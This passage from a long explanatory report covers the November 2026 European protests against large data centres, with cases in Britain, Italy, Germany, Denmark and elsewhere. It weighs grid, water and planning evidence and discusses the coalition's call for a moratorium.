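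The campaign continued on Independence Day, 6 December. The Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg had arrived in Turku by ferry two days earlier to take part, according to The New Finland's *Greta Thunberg arrives in Finland for Independence Day data centre protest* (2026). Several hundred people marched from the University of Helsinki to the Market Square, beside the presidential palace, according to the Russian outlet Life.ru's *Грета Тунберг вышла на митинг против строительства дата-центров в Хельсинки* (2026), which draws on Yle's coverage. Thunberg told the marchers that people around the world supported their demands, and she shouted a slogan in Finnish against data centres.

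The crowd was much smaller than on 7 November, even with a famous speaker. 24 Orë's *Mijëra njerëz në rrugët e Helsinkit në Ditën e Pavarësisë* (2026) reports about 3,500 people at an anti-fascist demonstration in the city the same day and about 1,000 at a nationalist procession. Some of the data centre campaigners may well have gone to the anti-fascist demonstration instead.

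## Britain: protests over grid connections, housing and water

The campaign's name came from Britain, but Britain's largest protest took place a week after the days of action. On Friday 6 November activists protested in the streets of London, according to Turki, and in Oxfordshire the Balanced Economy Project used the occasion to lobby councillors. Nobody seems to have published a head count for England or reported an event in Wales.

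In Scotland, campaigners marched on 14 November. Jones (2026), in *Communities and campaign groups plan Europe-wide action to stop “dirty” data centres*, asked supporters of the charity Action to Protect Rural Scotland to keep that Saturday free. Jones presented the march as Scotland's part in the days of action but did not explain the later date. Writing for Friends of the Earth Scotland, which coordinated the march, Stanners (2026) reports in *Thousands march to stop AI data centres* that more than 6,000 people filled Edinburgh's Royal Mile and gathered outside the Scottish Parliament. There seems to be no police figure, but even half that number would exceed the turnout at the Dublin march.

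More than 80 organisations, including trade unions and anti-poverty charities, backed the march, and 20 local campaigns took part. One campaign opposes a 200 MW data centre on green belt land at Hermiston, west of Edinburgh, and another opposes a 1 GW scheme at Chapelcross, in Dumfries and Galloway. After the Chapelcross application arrived, campaigners pressed the Scottish Government to say whether it would pause planning for hyperscale sites.

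Stanners warns that the 20 or more data centres proposed in Scotland would double the country's electricity demand. Scotland uses roughly 25,000 GWh a year, an average of 2.9 GW, and Alexander (2026), in *'Completely lacking in teeth'*, puts the projects planned or announced there at 6 GW or more. They could double demand by running at about half their capacity, but developers would have to build all of them, which is very unlikely.

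### Google's plan for a disused raceway

On 4 November, two days before the London protest, campaigners took a petition with nearly 55,000 names to Google's London headquarters. The petition opposes a data centre at Arena Essex, a former stock-car and speedway track in Thurrock, east of London. Carter (2026) reports in *Jamie Robins Challenges Google Over 54,000-name Petition* that the campaigners say Google refused to accept the petition, and that the company neither confirmed nor denied this.

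Google wants to build up to four data centre buildings, with 130,500 square metres of floor space, and a separate office building on a 52-hectare site. Its May 2025 application has two parts, according to Thurrock Council's *Notice under Article 15(3) of an application for planning permission*. Google seeks full permission to demolish the old structures, level the ground and build the access, but only outline permission for the data centres, so their detailed design would come later. Unless the council imposes a condition to prevent it, Google could clear the habitat before anyone has approved the final buildings.

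Racing ended in 2018. The site's bare, sandy ground and thin grass suit insects that cannot live in ordinary fields, though it may look like wasteland. Buglife's 38 Degrees petition, *Save Arena Essex*, lists the brown-banded carder bee and the five-banded weevil-wasp among hundreds of invertebrate species there. Nightingales and broad-leaved cudweed, an endangered plant, live there too.

Essex Wildlife Trust's *Arena Essex Raceway*, the most detailed objection, estimates that the project would destroy around half of the Local Wildlife Site, a local designation for valuable habitat, including more than 80 per cent of its best brownfield habitat. Google proposes to compensate mainly at Fingringhoe, on the other side of Essex. But Google accepts in its own assessment that Fingringhoe cannot replace the rarest grassland by itself, because it lies outside the area of Thames gravels where that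 grassland grows. Google has not yet named a site where that grassland could be replaced.

Google told Carter that it would guarantee a 10 per cent "biodiversity net gain" and keep a substantial part of the site for retained habitat and public open space. Ten per cent is the legal minimum for most developments in England. A standard formula turns the area, type and condition of habitats into units, and the developer must finish with 10 per cent more units than before. Arena Essex would lose 245 units, or 49 per cent of its present total, which must therefore be about 500. Google has to make up

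245 units lost + 50 units of required gain = 295 units.

The trust calculates that Fingringhoe would provide a net gain of only 204 units, about 90 too few. The published totals for Fingringhoe, 438 units before the work and 617 after, would give a net gain of 179. The shortfall would grow further because units count for less when they are in a different planning area.

The trust opposes the scheme, but most of this comes from Google's own documents. The trust also accepts that the plan for nightingales is fairly credible, since birds can fly to new habitat. Its complaint about the insect survey looks strong, because Google's consultants visited three times between May and July 2024, while Natural England, the government's wildlife adviser, recommends at least six visits over a longer season.

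Thurrock Council does not appear to have decided on the application. Its draft local plan, which sets out where development may go, includes the data centre. Of the 3,829 comments on the draft, 2,496 were about this site, according to *Over 55,000 people petition against Google data centre in Thurrock* (2026) in The New Statesman, a Ghanaian newspaper unconnected with the British magazine. The council aims to submit the plan to the government by 31 March 2027, and an independent examination would follow.

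Google argues that data centres are vital to the digital economy and that this one would regenerate the site and bring jobs. It also says it has no reasonable alternative site, but the trust says Google rejected other places for faults that Arena Essex shares, such as being in the Green Belt. Buglife wants Google to look elsewhere, not to stop building data centres. Google already has outline permission for another Essex site, on North Weald Airfield, which the local council granted in December 2025, according to North Weald Bassett Parish Council's *Google Data Centre*.

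### The queue for a grid connection

In February 2026 *Demand Connections Reform*, a consultation by Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, described a large and growing queue of customers waiting to connect to the grid, many with projects unlikely to be viable. It reported that developers of 140 proposed data centres had asked for about 50 GW. Britain's peak demand is about 45 GW. Campaigners soon took up the 50 GW figure, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to see weekend protests against ‘dirty datacentres’*.

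By July the queue for the high-voltage network had grown to 315 data centre projects seeking 73 GW, according to Envirotec's *Ofgem proposes grid connection fees to deter speculative data centre projects* (2026). Ofgem's press release had said "at least 80GW", but a spokesperson told The Stack that this was a mistake (*As 300 data centres jostle for new grid connections*). Some of the increase since February may come from better counting.

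Developers will probably build only a small part of this. The system operator, NESO, gave Alexander its long-term scenarios for all British data centres: 4 to 6 GW connected by 2030, and 6 to 15 GW by 2050. Even the highest of these is only about a fifth of what the queue contains:

15 GW ÷ 73 GW = 21 per cent.

IET's *Data centres face hefty fees to secure connections* explains that Britain has historically connected customers on a first-come, first-served basis, and that long waits led developers to apply speculatively. A company that wants one data centre can apply in several places and build wherever it gets power first. Others may hope to sell a site for more once it has a connection. These applications hold up everyone behind them in the queue. Ofgem's *Summary of Call for Input Responses* (2026) warns that they delay viable projects, including ones the government considers strategically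 important.

In July Ofgem's *Curate* (2026) proposed that data centre developers pay a commitment fee and meet fixed milestones. The fee would be 2.5 to 7.5 per cent of the average cost of a project, up to £712,500 per megawatt. Ofgem would refund it once the data centre had power, but developers would lose it if they left the queue or missed a milestone. The Stack's figure of £693 billion for the implied cost of the whole pipeline shows where the maximum comes from:

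£693 billion ÷ 73,000 MW = about £9.5 million per MW,

7.5 per cent of £9.5 million = about £712,000 per MW.

A 100 MW project would therefore have to provide as much as £71 million. That should discourage developers from holding five places for one building, though Google could raise the money far more easily than a small British company. The consultation closed on 16 September, and Ofgem does not appear to have announced a decision.

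### Do data centres delay new homes?

They have done so in west London. The London Assembly's planning committee discussed the problem again in a December 2025 report. Stop Dirty Data Centres links to that report to support its claim about empty homes.

In 2022 the Greater London Authority, the mayor's administration, warned housebuilders in Hillingdon, Ealing and Hounslow that the local grid was full and that some large schemes might have to wait until the 2030s. Data centres had contracted for much of its capacity. They cluster in the area because major fibre-optic cables run west from London towards Slough. The authority and the network companies then found a way to connect smaller housing schemes sooner, which made many delays much shorter than the warning suggested.

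A rough calculation shows why one data centre can matter so much to housebuilders. If a new flat needs about 2 kW at the busiest hour, then a 90 MW connection, the size of one planned at Iver, just outside London, would be enough for

90,000 kW ÷ 2 kW = 45,000 flats.

A data centre can also hold capacity for years before using it, and housebuilders have to work around the contract in the meantime.

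Electric cars and heat pumps, like data centres, add to the demand for grid capacity, and new substations take years to build. The resulting shortage also affects data centres. London had 99 in operation and 26 planned in November 2025, and the Greater London Authority calls energy the most critical constraint on their growth. The shortage is pushing new ones into the outer boroughs, where they often need long cables to reach the grid.

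The evidence supports the campaigners' claim that data centres are delaying homes in these three boroughs, but it does not show that this is happening across the country. The Assembly's report is the only source for the coalition's more dramatic claim that finished homes are standing empty.

### Water on the hottest days

The coalition is right that data centres need the most water in hot weather, at least in England. The Environment Agency found a clear summer peak in metered water use at about 200 data centres in 2024–25, according to The Ecologist's *Data centres cooling drives heatwave demand*. The agency considers this a risk in London and the south-east, where water is already scarce.

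The industry replies that most data centres use very little water. techUK's *New report sheds light on commercial data centres’ water usage in England* (2025) presents a survey that the trade body ran with the Environment Agency. Of the data centres surveyed, 51 per cent had waterless cooling and 64 per cent used less than 10 million litres a year, which is less than a typical leisure centre uses.

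Both can be true, because a few sites use most of the water. MOSL, which runs the water market for businesses in England, commissioned a separate analysis of the same meter data. The 200 data centres used 1,066 million litres in total, and six users accounted for 65 per cent of that:

- the six largest averaged about 115 million litres each, and
- the other 194 averaged about 1.9 million litres each.

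The typical data centre in techUK's survey is therefore a poor guide to how much water a big new one will use. The Equinix data centre planned in Amsterdam would need 1.1 billion litres a year, slightly more than all 200 of these combined. The Environment Agency also cautions that its analysis did not consider AI hyperscale sites.

The differences come from how the data centres get rid of their servers' heat. One way is to evaporate water, which carries away about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat per litre. A data centre that relied on this alone would evaporate about 1,500 litres for every megawatt-hour of heat. For 90 MW of servers at full load, that would come to

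90 MW × 24 hours × 1,500 litres = about 3.2 million litres a day.

Data centres can also circulate the same water or refrigerant in a closed loop, with fans and compressors, like those in an air conditioner, pushing the heat into the outside air. This uses hardly any water but more electricity, especially in hot weather. Hybrid systems, which techUK found in 44 per cent of data centres, use air when it is cool and switch to water when it is hot, causing the summer peak in water use. Affinity Water, which supplies areas around London, told a parliamentary inquiry that demand can range from a few thousand litres a day to potentially 10 million.

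Cooling a data centre with less water takes more energy. Cooling accounts for a third of total energy use in some data centres, according to Imperial College London's *Evidence submission to the inquiry into risks and opportunities*, and using water can reduce this considerably. A "waterless" data centre may also use water indirectly if the extra electricity comes from a power station that evaporates water for cooling, though very little if it comes from a wind farm.

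Nationally, data centres still use little water. Water UK, the water companies' trade association, estimates that they use 6.6 million litres a day on average, about as much as 20,000 homes, and 14 million at peak times. If capacity trebles by 2030, average use would rise to 19.8 million litres a day and peak use to 42 million. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, found that The Times had presented the peak figures as everyday use. By comparison, the Environment Agency estimates peak use at about 24 million litres a day for the 40 per cent of England's golf courses that take their own water.

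The local risk is more serious, because a water company has to supply everyone on the hottest day of the year. WRc, a water consultancy, warns in *Data centre study calls for new reporting framework to manage water use* that data centres would probably use the most water on the same days as households. The national forecast of water supply and demand published in November 2025 left out data centre growth. WRc recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting of water use. In May a House of Lords committee proposed requiring planning authorities to consult water companies before approving a data centre. Both measures would help, because water companies now plan their supplies without knowing how much the largest users will need.

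### The court case over Iver

Global Action Plan and Foxglove went to court over the 90 MW data centre at Iver, the Buckinghamshire village where residents later joined the protests of February 2026. The developer, Greystoke, wanted to build it on a former landfill site in the Green Belt. The local council refused permission, but Angela Rayner, then deputy prime minister, overruled it. The law firm Leigh Day announced the challenge that August in *Legal challenge launched over government approval of Buckinghamshire hyperscale data centre* (2025).

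The two groups argued that the decision ignored the site's vast demand for electricity and water and did not properly consider its effect on the climate. The main legal question was whether Rayner could approve the project without an environmental impact assessment. In England, a developer has to carry out an assessment only if the authorities first decide that the project is likely to have significant effects on the environment. Critics said the government had "blindly accepted" the assurances it received about Iver.

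The government later admitted that it had made a mistake in granting permission, Computer Weekly reports. Action Network's *AI and data centres*, a campaigners' event page, says that Global Action Plan won the case. Computer Weekly still described the permission as under challenge at the end of February 2026, so the win may have come later, or the campaigners may be counting the government's admission as a win. No published account seems to give the final court order.

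Winning the case would not necessarily stop the data centre, because when a court cancels a planning permission, the application normally goes back to the minister, who can approve it again after a proper assessment. But the government's admission raised doubts about similar approvals elsewhere. At Thurrock, Google has avoided this problem by submitting an environmental statement with its application.

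### Why the government wants to build faster

On 28 October 2026, nine days before the London protest, the government published HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) alongside the Budget, explaining more clearly why it wants more data centres. The covenant argues that Britain cannot rely entirely on foreign data centres once the health service, defence and other critical services depend on AI. If computing power became scarce worldwide, a country without its own might have to wait. The government estimates that Britain will need 6 GW of AI data centres by 2030, which equals NESO's highest scenario for data centres of every kind by that date.

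In return for faster planning and help with power, "strategic" data centres would have to meet five tests. They must

- pay the energy costs they cause,
- agree on a plan to invest in the local area,
- meet high environmental standards,
- create jobs and apprenticeships, and
- strengthen national security.

The government encourages other data centres to meet the tests but does not require them to. It also argues that new data centres could lower electricity bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid, though the Irish study suggests that their demand can also raise bills.

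Under the environmental test, new sites should minimise their use of public water supplies, for example with closed-loop cooling, and have a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or lower. This ratio is the building's total electricity use divided by that of its servers and other computing equipment, so a site with 90 MW of equipment could use up to 27 MW more for cooling and everything else. Strategic sites would also have to publish annual reports on their energy and water use, which would fill part of the gap that WRc identified.

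Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland called the covenant "completely lacking in teeth". The British government plans to reserve grid connections for strategic data centres, whereas the Dutch regulator puts housing first. NESO would like some of these data centres to be in Scotland, where wind farms often produce more power than the network can carry south. It has suggested that up to 20 per cent of future data centre demand could go there, though it told Alexander that this was not a forecast or a target. In its scenarios for 2030, that would be 0.8 to 1.2 GW, and the Chapelcross scheme alone could use almost all of it.

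Gas may be the hardest part to defend. Developers of several large projects, including ones near Slough and Cardiff, are considering on-site gas turbines, Alexander reports, citing the BBC. A government spokesperson said it expected data centres to use clean power, with exceptions "only in extremely limited circumstances". But the government's plans allow strategic data centres to generate power on site until they get a grid connection, and the queue is so long that some could do so for years.

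## Italy, Germany, Poland, Denmark and other countries: local committees and small protests

Italy's largest protest took place four weeks before the days of action. On Saturday 10 October 2026, about 1,000 people met in Piazza della Scala in Milan, in front of the city hall. The Rete Stop Data Center, a network of local committees, organised the protest and called it Italy's first national demonstration against data centres. Many of the committees are in Lombardy, the region around Milan, but others came from Piedmont and Lazio.

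Press counts of the Milan protest range from hundreds to 2,000. The lowest is in Zazoom's *Presidio Stop Data Center a Milano centinaia in piazza Scala* (2026), an aggregator's summary of a report in la Repubblica, and the highest is in Zazoom's *Milano i No data center* (2026), which summarises the left-wing daily il manifesto. The Associated Press, in the report carried by ABC News, counted more than 1,000 people and around 40 committees. Infoaut's *Milano* (2026) gives a thousand, which is the most convincing figure because Infoaut is an activist site and had reason to prefer a bigger one.

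Domani's *Data center, da Milano parte la rivolta contro i giganti del digitale* compared the square to an open-air assembly. Each speaker named a town and described the project planned there. The committees had mostly started with meetings in their own towns. They then exchanged documents and got to know people elsewhere who had already learned to read permits and plans.

### Why the data centres go to Lombardy

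Lombardy is Italy's main centre for digital infrastructure. Milan is the country's financial capital, and many Italian networks connect to each other there, so servers near the city can respond to banks and businesses with very little delay. The plain around it has large plots close to motorways and high-voltage lines. As in Dublin, existing data centres attract more.

Between Milan and Pavia, a city about 35 kilometres to the south, there are more than fifteen sites either running or waiting for approval, according to La Provincia Pavese's *Data center*. It and Domani describe these disputes, all but one of them in the area around the two cities:

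| Place | Project | Local opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Siziano | Campus with four data centres running, two starting up and one awaiting approval | One of the first committees |
| Lacchiarella | Campus of about 230,000 square metres, with more than €3 billion of announced investment | Demonstration in July |
| Rho | Three projects close together | Petition, public meetings and a march of more than 600 people on 3 October |
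| Certosa di Pavia | One project, size not reported | Committee working with a physicist from the University of Pavia |
| Travagliato, near Brescia | One data centre on 14 hectares of farmland | Committee formed to study the plans |

The press reports do not say how much power the Lacchiarella campus would use, but the cost gives a rough idea. The Microsoft towers in Amsterdam cost about €1 billion for 78 MW. At the same price,

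€3 billion ÷ €1 billion × 78 MW = 234 MW,

more than twice the capacity of the two Berlin campuses. The real figure would be much lower if the €3 billion also has to pay for chips.

At Certosa, the physicist Sergio Manera has helped the committee to study the project's electricity use, its waste heat and its distance from the nearest homes. Heat is a reasonable thing to worry about. A 100 MW data centre on 20 hectares would give off

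100,000,000 watts ÷ 200,000 square metres = 500 watts per square metre,

about half as much as the midday summer sun delivers to the same ground, and it would do so at night as well. Wind and rising air carry most of this away, so the effect should weaken quickly with distance. How quickly depends on the site, and no measurements from Lombardy seem to be available.

### Who gives permission

Italian municipalities decide in their land-use plans where data centres may go, issue the building permits and collect the fees that developers pay. Neighbouring towns may get the noise and the power lines without the fees, which helps to explain why committees from different towns joined forces.

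Environmental approval depends largely on the backup generators, as in Finland. If these have a combined fuel capacity of more than 50 MW, the authorities have to decide whether the project needs an environmental impact assessment. From 300 MW, an assessment is compulsory. A diesel generator turns roughly 40 per cent of its fuel into electricity, so the two thresholds correspond to

50 MW × 0.4 = 20 MW of electricity, and

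300 MW × 0.4 = 120 MW of electricity.

A developer can therefore build quite a large data centre without a full assessment if officials decide at the earlier stage that it does not need one.

The committees want a moratorium on new permits until Italy has more precise rules on environmental effects and planning, and until residents have a real say in the decisions. They also want a national plan and a joint assessment of projects that are close together. European law already requires authorities to consider a project's effects together with those of existing and approved projects nearby. But if several proposals in a place like Rho are awaiting approval at the same time, each developer can leave the others out of its assessment. The committees have found a real gap, which the authorities could close without stopping construction.

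The Milan protesters also opposed a law on data centres that Lombardy passed in June. On 21 November the network returned to the city, this time marching to the headquarters of the regional government. Zazoom's *Milano corteo contro i Data center* (2026), a summary of an article in Il Giorno, confirms that the march took place but gives no attendance figure.

The network's aims are unclear. According to La Provincia Pavese, the committees object less to data centres as such than to having so many in one area. The network's own statement after the October demonstration was much harsher, describing the expansion as colonisation and demanding an immediate stop to "devastating" projects. A national network could not easily recommend that developers go elsewhere, though that could satisfy a local committee.

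It is unclear what happened in Italy on 6 and 7 November. The Associated Press listed Italy among the participating countries but described only one Italian protest, the one in October. The network probably had nothing bigger planned for the November weekend.

### Berlin: a dozen people at a former gasworks

On Friday 6 November, about a dozen people protested outside the two data-centre campuses in Mariendorf, in southern Berlin. The organisers called it the city's first protest against data centres and AI. The campuses are behind a fence on the site of a former gas plant, and Turki saw only security staff and construction workers there. Both campuses were already partly running but still under construction.

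The spokesperson, Caro Weber, complained to the Associated Press about "blind construction of data centers" all over Germany without regard for the environment. Fabian Halfer, an urban researcher who took part, also complained of needing "a lot of forensic research" to learn anything about the effects of such sites.

The operating company had planned an open day for that afternoon. Weber said it cancelled the event for security reasons, and that the protesters wanted to make powerful corporations "a bit frightened". The company's caution is understandable, especially since activists broke into the Amsterdam site on the same day. But the cancellation denied neighbours a rare chance to see the data centre and probably strengthened the complaint about secrecy. Neither NTT Data nor Virtus, which run the campuses, seems to have replied publicly to the protest.

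The Saturday conference in Berlin drew more than 130 people, over ten times as many. The environmental group Grüne Liga organised it with the initiative Nodes of Resistance. Not everyone there wanted to stop construction. Nikolas Becker, head of policy at the German Informatics Society, told Turki that data centres were "fundamentally necessary to maintain sovereignty", but that Germany should first work out what it wants to use AI for.

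German campaigners have had more success with petitions. In the summer of 2026 AlgorithmWatch collected more than 160,000 signatures against the government's plan to relax the Energy Efficiency Act. Together with the Munich Environmental Institute, it then got more than 20,000 people to email members of parliament, Turki reports. The Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left Party accepted the petition, while the Christian Democrats, who govern with the Social Democrats, declined it.

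The act limits how much energy data centres may waste. The version parliament passed in 2023 requires those that open from July 2026 to reach a power usage effectiveness of 1.2 within two years, which is stricter than the 1.3 in the British government's test. New data centres must also pass on some of their waste heat for reuse. Julian Bothe of AlgorithmWatch accused the Christian Democrats of wanting to weaken the rules even more than the government's draft would. Parliament was due to vote in November, but the outcome is unclear.

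In October, opponents of a data centre planned at Eiche, in the municipality of Ahrensfelde just outside Berlin, submitted a petition to their local representatives, according to MOZ's *Rechenzentrum Eiche*. Unlike the Mariendorf campuses, this project was still being planned, the stage at which residents have the best chance of changing or stopping it.

### Denmark: Microsoft near Køge

Danish campaigners announced two hours of speeches and music for the afternoon of Saturday 7 November at a Microsoft data centre in Lille Skensved, a village near Køge, south-west of Copenhagen. A Bloomberg photograph in the Deccan Chronicle confirms that the demonstration took place. The turnout is unclear because the most detailed account, B.T.'s *Demonstranter går lørdag i kamp mod danske datacentre* (2026), was published that morning, before the protest. The article also does not give the site's size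 in megawatts.

Lukas Grundtvig of the Green Youth Movement, a Danish climate group, helped to organise the event. He wanted Denmark to halt all its large data centre projects and to discuss as a society how to use its energy and resources. He called a data centre "the neighbour from hell" because of light, noise and air pollution from gas generators, and said that people nearby might be unable to sell their homes. These complaints are about data centres in general, and B.T. gives no evidence that the site at Lille Skensved runs on gas or that house sales there have suffered.

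B.T. also cites a United Nations University estimate that data centres worldwide used 4,500 billion litres of water in 2025. Cooling alone cannot explain so much. The world's data centres use very roughly 500,000 GWh of electricity a year. Even if all of them relied on evaporation, which takes about 1,500 litres per megawatt-hour, they would need only about

500,000,000 megawatt-hours × 1,500 litres = 750 billion litres.

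Most of the total must therefore be water used elsewhere, mainly to generate the electricity. B.T. hints at this by mentioning power plant cooling. Denmark gets much of its electricity from wind turbines, which need no cooling water, so the global figure is a poor guide to a Danish data centre's water use.

Local opposition in Denmark had already succeeded in stopping projects before the November protests. In October, residents' resistance ended a planned data centre at Bjæverskov, also near Køge, and Greve municipality dropped a larger project after local protests. Also in October, the western municipality of Varde declined to decide on a data centre that Microsoft plans there and asked for a minister to decide instead, according to Computerworld's *Sendes til hjørne* (2026).

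The industry's response was unusually apologetic. Henrik Hansen, the director of the trade body Datacenter Industrien, admitted that "we have not been good enough at listening" to local people. He promised more dialogue and better information about why companies build data centres, but did not promise any change in what they build. Microsoft's manager for local communities in Denmark, Hamad Sheraz Rovsing, told the Danish edition of Computerworld that the company wanted to invest where it was welcome (*Her er metoderne*, 2026). Taken literally, this would let any town that opposed a Microsoft data centre block it. What happens in Varde should show whether Microsoft means it that way.

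Denmark is a small part of Microsoft's plans. The company intends to invest about 500 billion kroner (€67 billion) in data centres worldwide by 2028, according to *Microsofts milliarder i datacentre har fået lokalsamfund til at rejse sig* (Raun, 2026). Melanie Nakagawa, Microsoft's head of sustainability, told Raun that neighbours now ask far more questions than before and that the company tries to find solutions with them.

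The Danish business minister, Martin Lidegaard, has announced a national data centre strategy. It should establish how many data centres the country needs and where they would best fit the grid and the supply of green energy. The campaigners in Finland want much the same from their government. Hansen supports the Danish strategy because he hopes it will give mayors and councils the means to handle these cases without bearing the whole responsibility. Grundtvig's group wants the projects halted while the strategy is discussed, but the government does not appear to have agreed.

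### Spain, Poland, France and Austria

Spain had the most events, with about twenty of the 75 that organisers had announced across Europe by the eve of the protests (del Castillo, 2026, *España lidera la primera movilización europea contra los centros de datos*). The Spanish events stretched from Aragon in the north-east to Andalusia in the south (Martínez and Carballar, 2026, *Acciones contra los centros de datos en toda España*). The words "Opacity is absolute" appear in Martínez and Carballar's headline, and Halfer made a similar complaint in Berlin.

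The best-documented plan was for a march in Zaragoza, the capital of Aragon, on 7 November, with another protest in Huesca the day before. More than ten local groups supported them. According to *Aragón se planta contra los megacentros de datos* (González Izagirre, 2026), the groups objected to the data centres' use of water, energy and land, to privileges for big technology companies and to the lack of democratic control. Amazon has run data centres around both cities since 2022, and Aragon has become one of Spain's main locations for them.

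These reports all came out before the events, so they include no turnout figures. On 11 November the campaign Tu Nube Seca Mi Río published a map of all the Spanish actions. The map is weaker evidence than an independent report because the campaign is part of the movement. Spain probably had the most events in Europe, but there is no evidence that it had the most participants.

Campaigners planned to protest outside the Polish parliament in Warsaw, according to a Guardian report that InternetUA relayed. Protesting there instead of at a building site suits a campaign for a moratorium, since only politicians could impose one nationwide. The report, published before the protest, does not mention a particular Polish project, and it is unclear how many people came.

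The Paris event on 5 November was more about AI than about any particular data centre. Its title, "Résister à l'IA-bsurde", is a pun on "IA", the French abbreviation for AI, and "absurde". The Stop Dirty Data Centres calendar describes an evening devoted to the fight against artificial intelligence, at a circus venue in the east of the city. Les Soulèvements de la Terre also invited people to mobilise against individual projects in the Paris region and elsewhere. No turnout figure is available for this event either.

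Activists in Vienna protested in the streets on the Friday, but Turki does not give their number or target. A local protest in August had opposed a Google data centre at Kronstorf, in northern Austria. The coalition also translated its slogan into Portuguese and Romanian, which suggests it had supporters who speak those languages but is not evidence of a protest in Portugal or Romania.

### What a dozen protesters can show about opinion

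Owen Espley, the coalition's coordinator, told the Associated Press that elected leaders believed the hype about AI and that there was "a gulf" between them and the public. Opponents could cite the low turnout in Mariendorf to dispute this, but turnout can't settle the matter for either side, because even the big marches drew a tiny part of the population.

Turnout depends heavily on how many people already belong to a group. The Milan demonstration had

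1,000 people ÷ 40 committees = 25 people per committee,

only about twice as many as the whole Berlin rally. Lombardy did not necessarily have much angrier residents than Berlin. It had more committees, and they had spent months getting to know one another. The time and place also matter. The Milan protesters met in the city centre on a Saturday, while those in Berlin had to get to the edge of the city at one o'clock on a working day.

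Having a project nearby makes an even bigger difference to turnout. Rho has about 50,000 inhabitants, so a march of 600 was equal to more than 1 per cent of the town, though some marchers may have come from elsewhere. The same share of Berlin's population would be about 44,000 people, but most Berliners do not live near Mariendorf.

Opinion polls are better evidence because they include people who would never join a protest. The main European poll is the five-country Savanta survey that Beyond Fossil Fuels and other campaign groups published in October 2025. Its national samples were representative, with a margin of error of about ±3 percentage points, so a clear majority in a sample probably reflects a majority in that country.

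According to the groups' summary, a "staggering majority" of respondents did not want new data centres to slow the energy transition, drain water resources or make electricity more expensive. Respondents were also very concerned about rising energy consumption. This supports the campaigners' view that their worries are widely shared, although almost anyone would oppose higher bills and less water. The result does not show that most people want a moratorium or would still object to a data centre that avoided these harms.

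The two Finnish polls of 2026 showed that the wording of a question can matter a great deal. The Savanta survey is also a year older than the protests. It covers only two of the countries in this section, Germany and Spain, so it cannot support any claim about public opinion in Italy, Denmark, Poland, France or Austria.

Espley is therefore probably right that many people are more worried about data centres than their governments are, at least in the countries surveyed. The small protests do not contradict this, since people can be worried without protesting. But they suggest that in places such as Berlin, the campaign could not yet turn that worry into large protests.

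Opponents in Bjæverskov and Greve got results before the European campaign had held any events in Denmark, probably because local councils have more reason than national politicians to listen to small groups. National politicians can easily ignore a dozen people, but a few hundred angry residents may be enough to decide a council's next election.

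## The demand for a moratorium

Residents of Bjæverskov and Greve stopped individual projects, but the Stop Dirty Data Centres coalition calls on its website for "an immediate moratorium on large data centres in Europe". It asks elected leaders to introduce moratoria at local, national and European level. These would pause construction "until we, the people, have democratically decided" what it takes for AI and data centres to serve people and the planet.

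### What the demand leaves open

Without a definition of "large", nobody can tell how much of the industry a halt would cover. Dutch thresholds vary widely. Amsterdam's current policy covers data centres with more than 2,000 square metres of floor area and a connection of more than 5 MVA, or roughly 5 MW (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2026). The national hyperscale rule starts at 70 MW and 10 hectares. Microsoft's towers on the Plimsollweg are far above the city's threshold, but the national rule does not cover them. A halt that copied the national definition would therefore not have applied to the project that drew the most attention in November.

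It is also unclear whether the pause would apply to projects that already have permits. A literal pause in "data centre construction" would stop work on approved sites, but Turki describes the demand as a pause on new large-scale projects, which would let approved ones continue. The difference is large in places such as Dublin and Amsterdam, where much of the growth expected over the next few years would come from projects that already have a permit or a grid contract.

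The coalition gives no end date. It wants the halt to last until there is a democratic decision, but does not say on its website whether a parliament, a referendum or a citizens' assembly should make it. An elected government could reply that it has already decided in favour of data centres. Turki reports two other versions of the condition. On 6 November the pause was to last until social and environmental concerns had been addressed, and on 10 November Turki wrote that it was to last until there was a democratic framework for choosing projects. A parliament could pass such a framework in a year or two, but people might never agree that all the concerns had been addressed.

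In July, Thorne and colleagues proposed a more practical test. They want the European Commission to show

- how much additional capacity Europe needs,
- who will benefit from it,
- how projects will avoid environmental harm,
- how the expansion fits with binding climate commitments,
- how data centres will support new renewable generation instead of competing for existing supplies, and
- how governments will protect households from higher costs.

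Officials could work through this list, but the paper does not specify who should judge the answers. The Commission would not be a neutral judge of its own plans.

The demand's vagueness probably helps keep the coalition together. The Irish campaign would lift a moratorium after a cost-benefit analysis and the Finnish campaign after new regulation, while some groups do not want construction to resume at all.

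### Who could order a halt

Municipalities can act fastest, at least in the Netherlands. A Dutch council can take a preparatory decision, which the government also used for hyperscale sites. Gemeente Haarlemmermeer's *Voorbereidingsbesluit Datacenters* (2019) is the official notice of one such decision, which took effect the next day and lasted a year. Officials had to set aside applications for building permits, nobody could change the use of land or buildings, and no one could object or appeal.

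Local councils elsewhere may have less freedom. South Dublin's councillors voted for a ban in 2022, but a minister overturned it. Councils also have little power over projects that already have permits, because cancelling a permit can make them liable for compensation. Haarlemmermeer commissioned two studies of this risk in 2020 and kept both secret to protect its financial interests, according to the policy it adopted that year (Gemeente Haarlemmermeer, 2020).

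National governments have more options. They can change planning law, as the Dutch did for hyperscale sites, or restrict grid connections, as the Irish regulator did around Dublin. Godfrey's article *Stop Dirty Data Centres* also mentions a Spanish royal decree that tightens oversight of data centres and Danish emergency measures that put them at the back of the queue for grid connections. A parliament could also pass a law to stop approved projects, though the state would probably have to compensate the developers. It would be cheaper to take back grid capacity that developers have reserved but not used. Britain's regulator is considering something similar for its connection queue.

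The European Union would find it hardest to impose a halt. Under the EU treaties, environmental measures that affect land use or town planning normally need the agreement of every member government, so a single country could block them. Only the Commission can propose EU laws, and it currently wants faster construction. A European moratorium would therefore most likely have to be a set of national moratoriums. The Union could do little about existing permits, but it can set efficiency and reporting rules for data centres already running.

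EU law may also limit what councils and governments can do. BRO's *Dienstenrichtlijn, onderbouwing parapluplan datacenters gemeente Haarlemmermeer* (2020), a legal assessment by a planning consultancy, concludes that the EU's Services Directive probably applies to restrictions on data centres, though there was no case law yet. If so, a restriction must

- treat companies alike whatever their nationality,
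- serve an important public interest, and
- go no further than necessary.

BRO thought that preventing an overloaded grid and keeping land for other businesses were good enough reasons for a halt in Haarlemmermeer. A country would find it harder to justify an indefinite halt that also covered regions with spare power, such as northern Finland.

### Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer, 2019–2020

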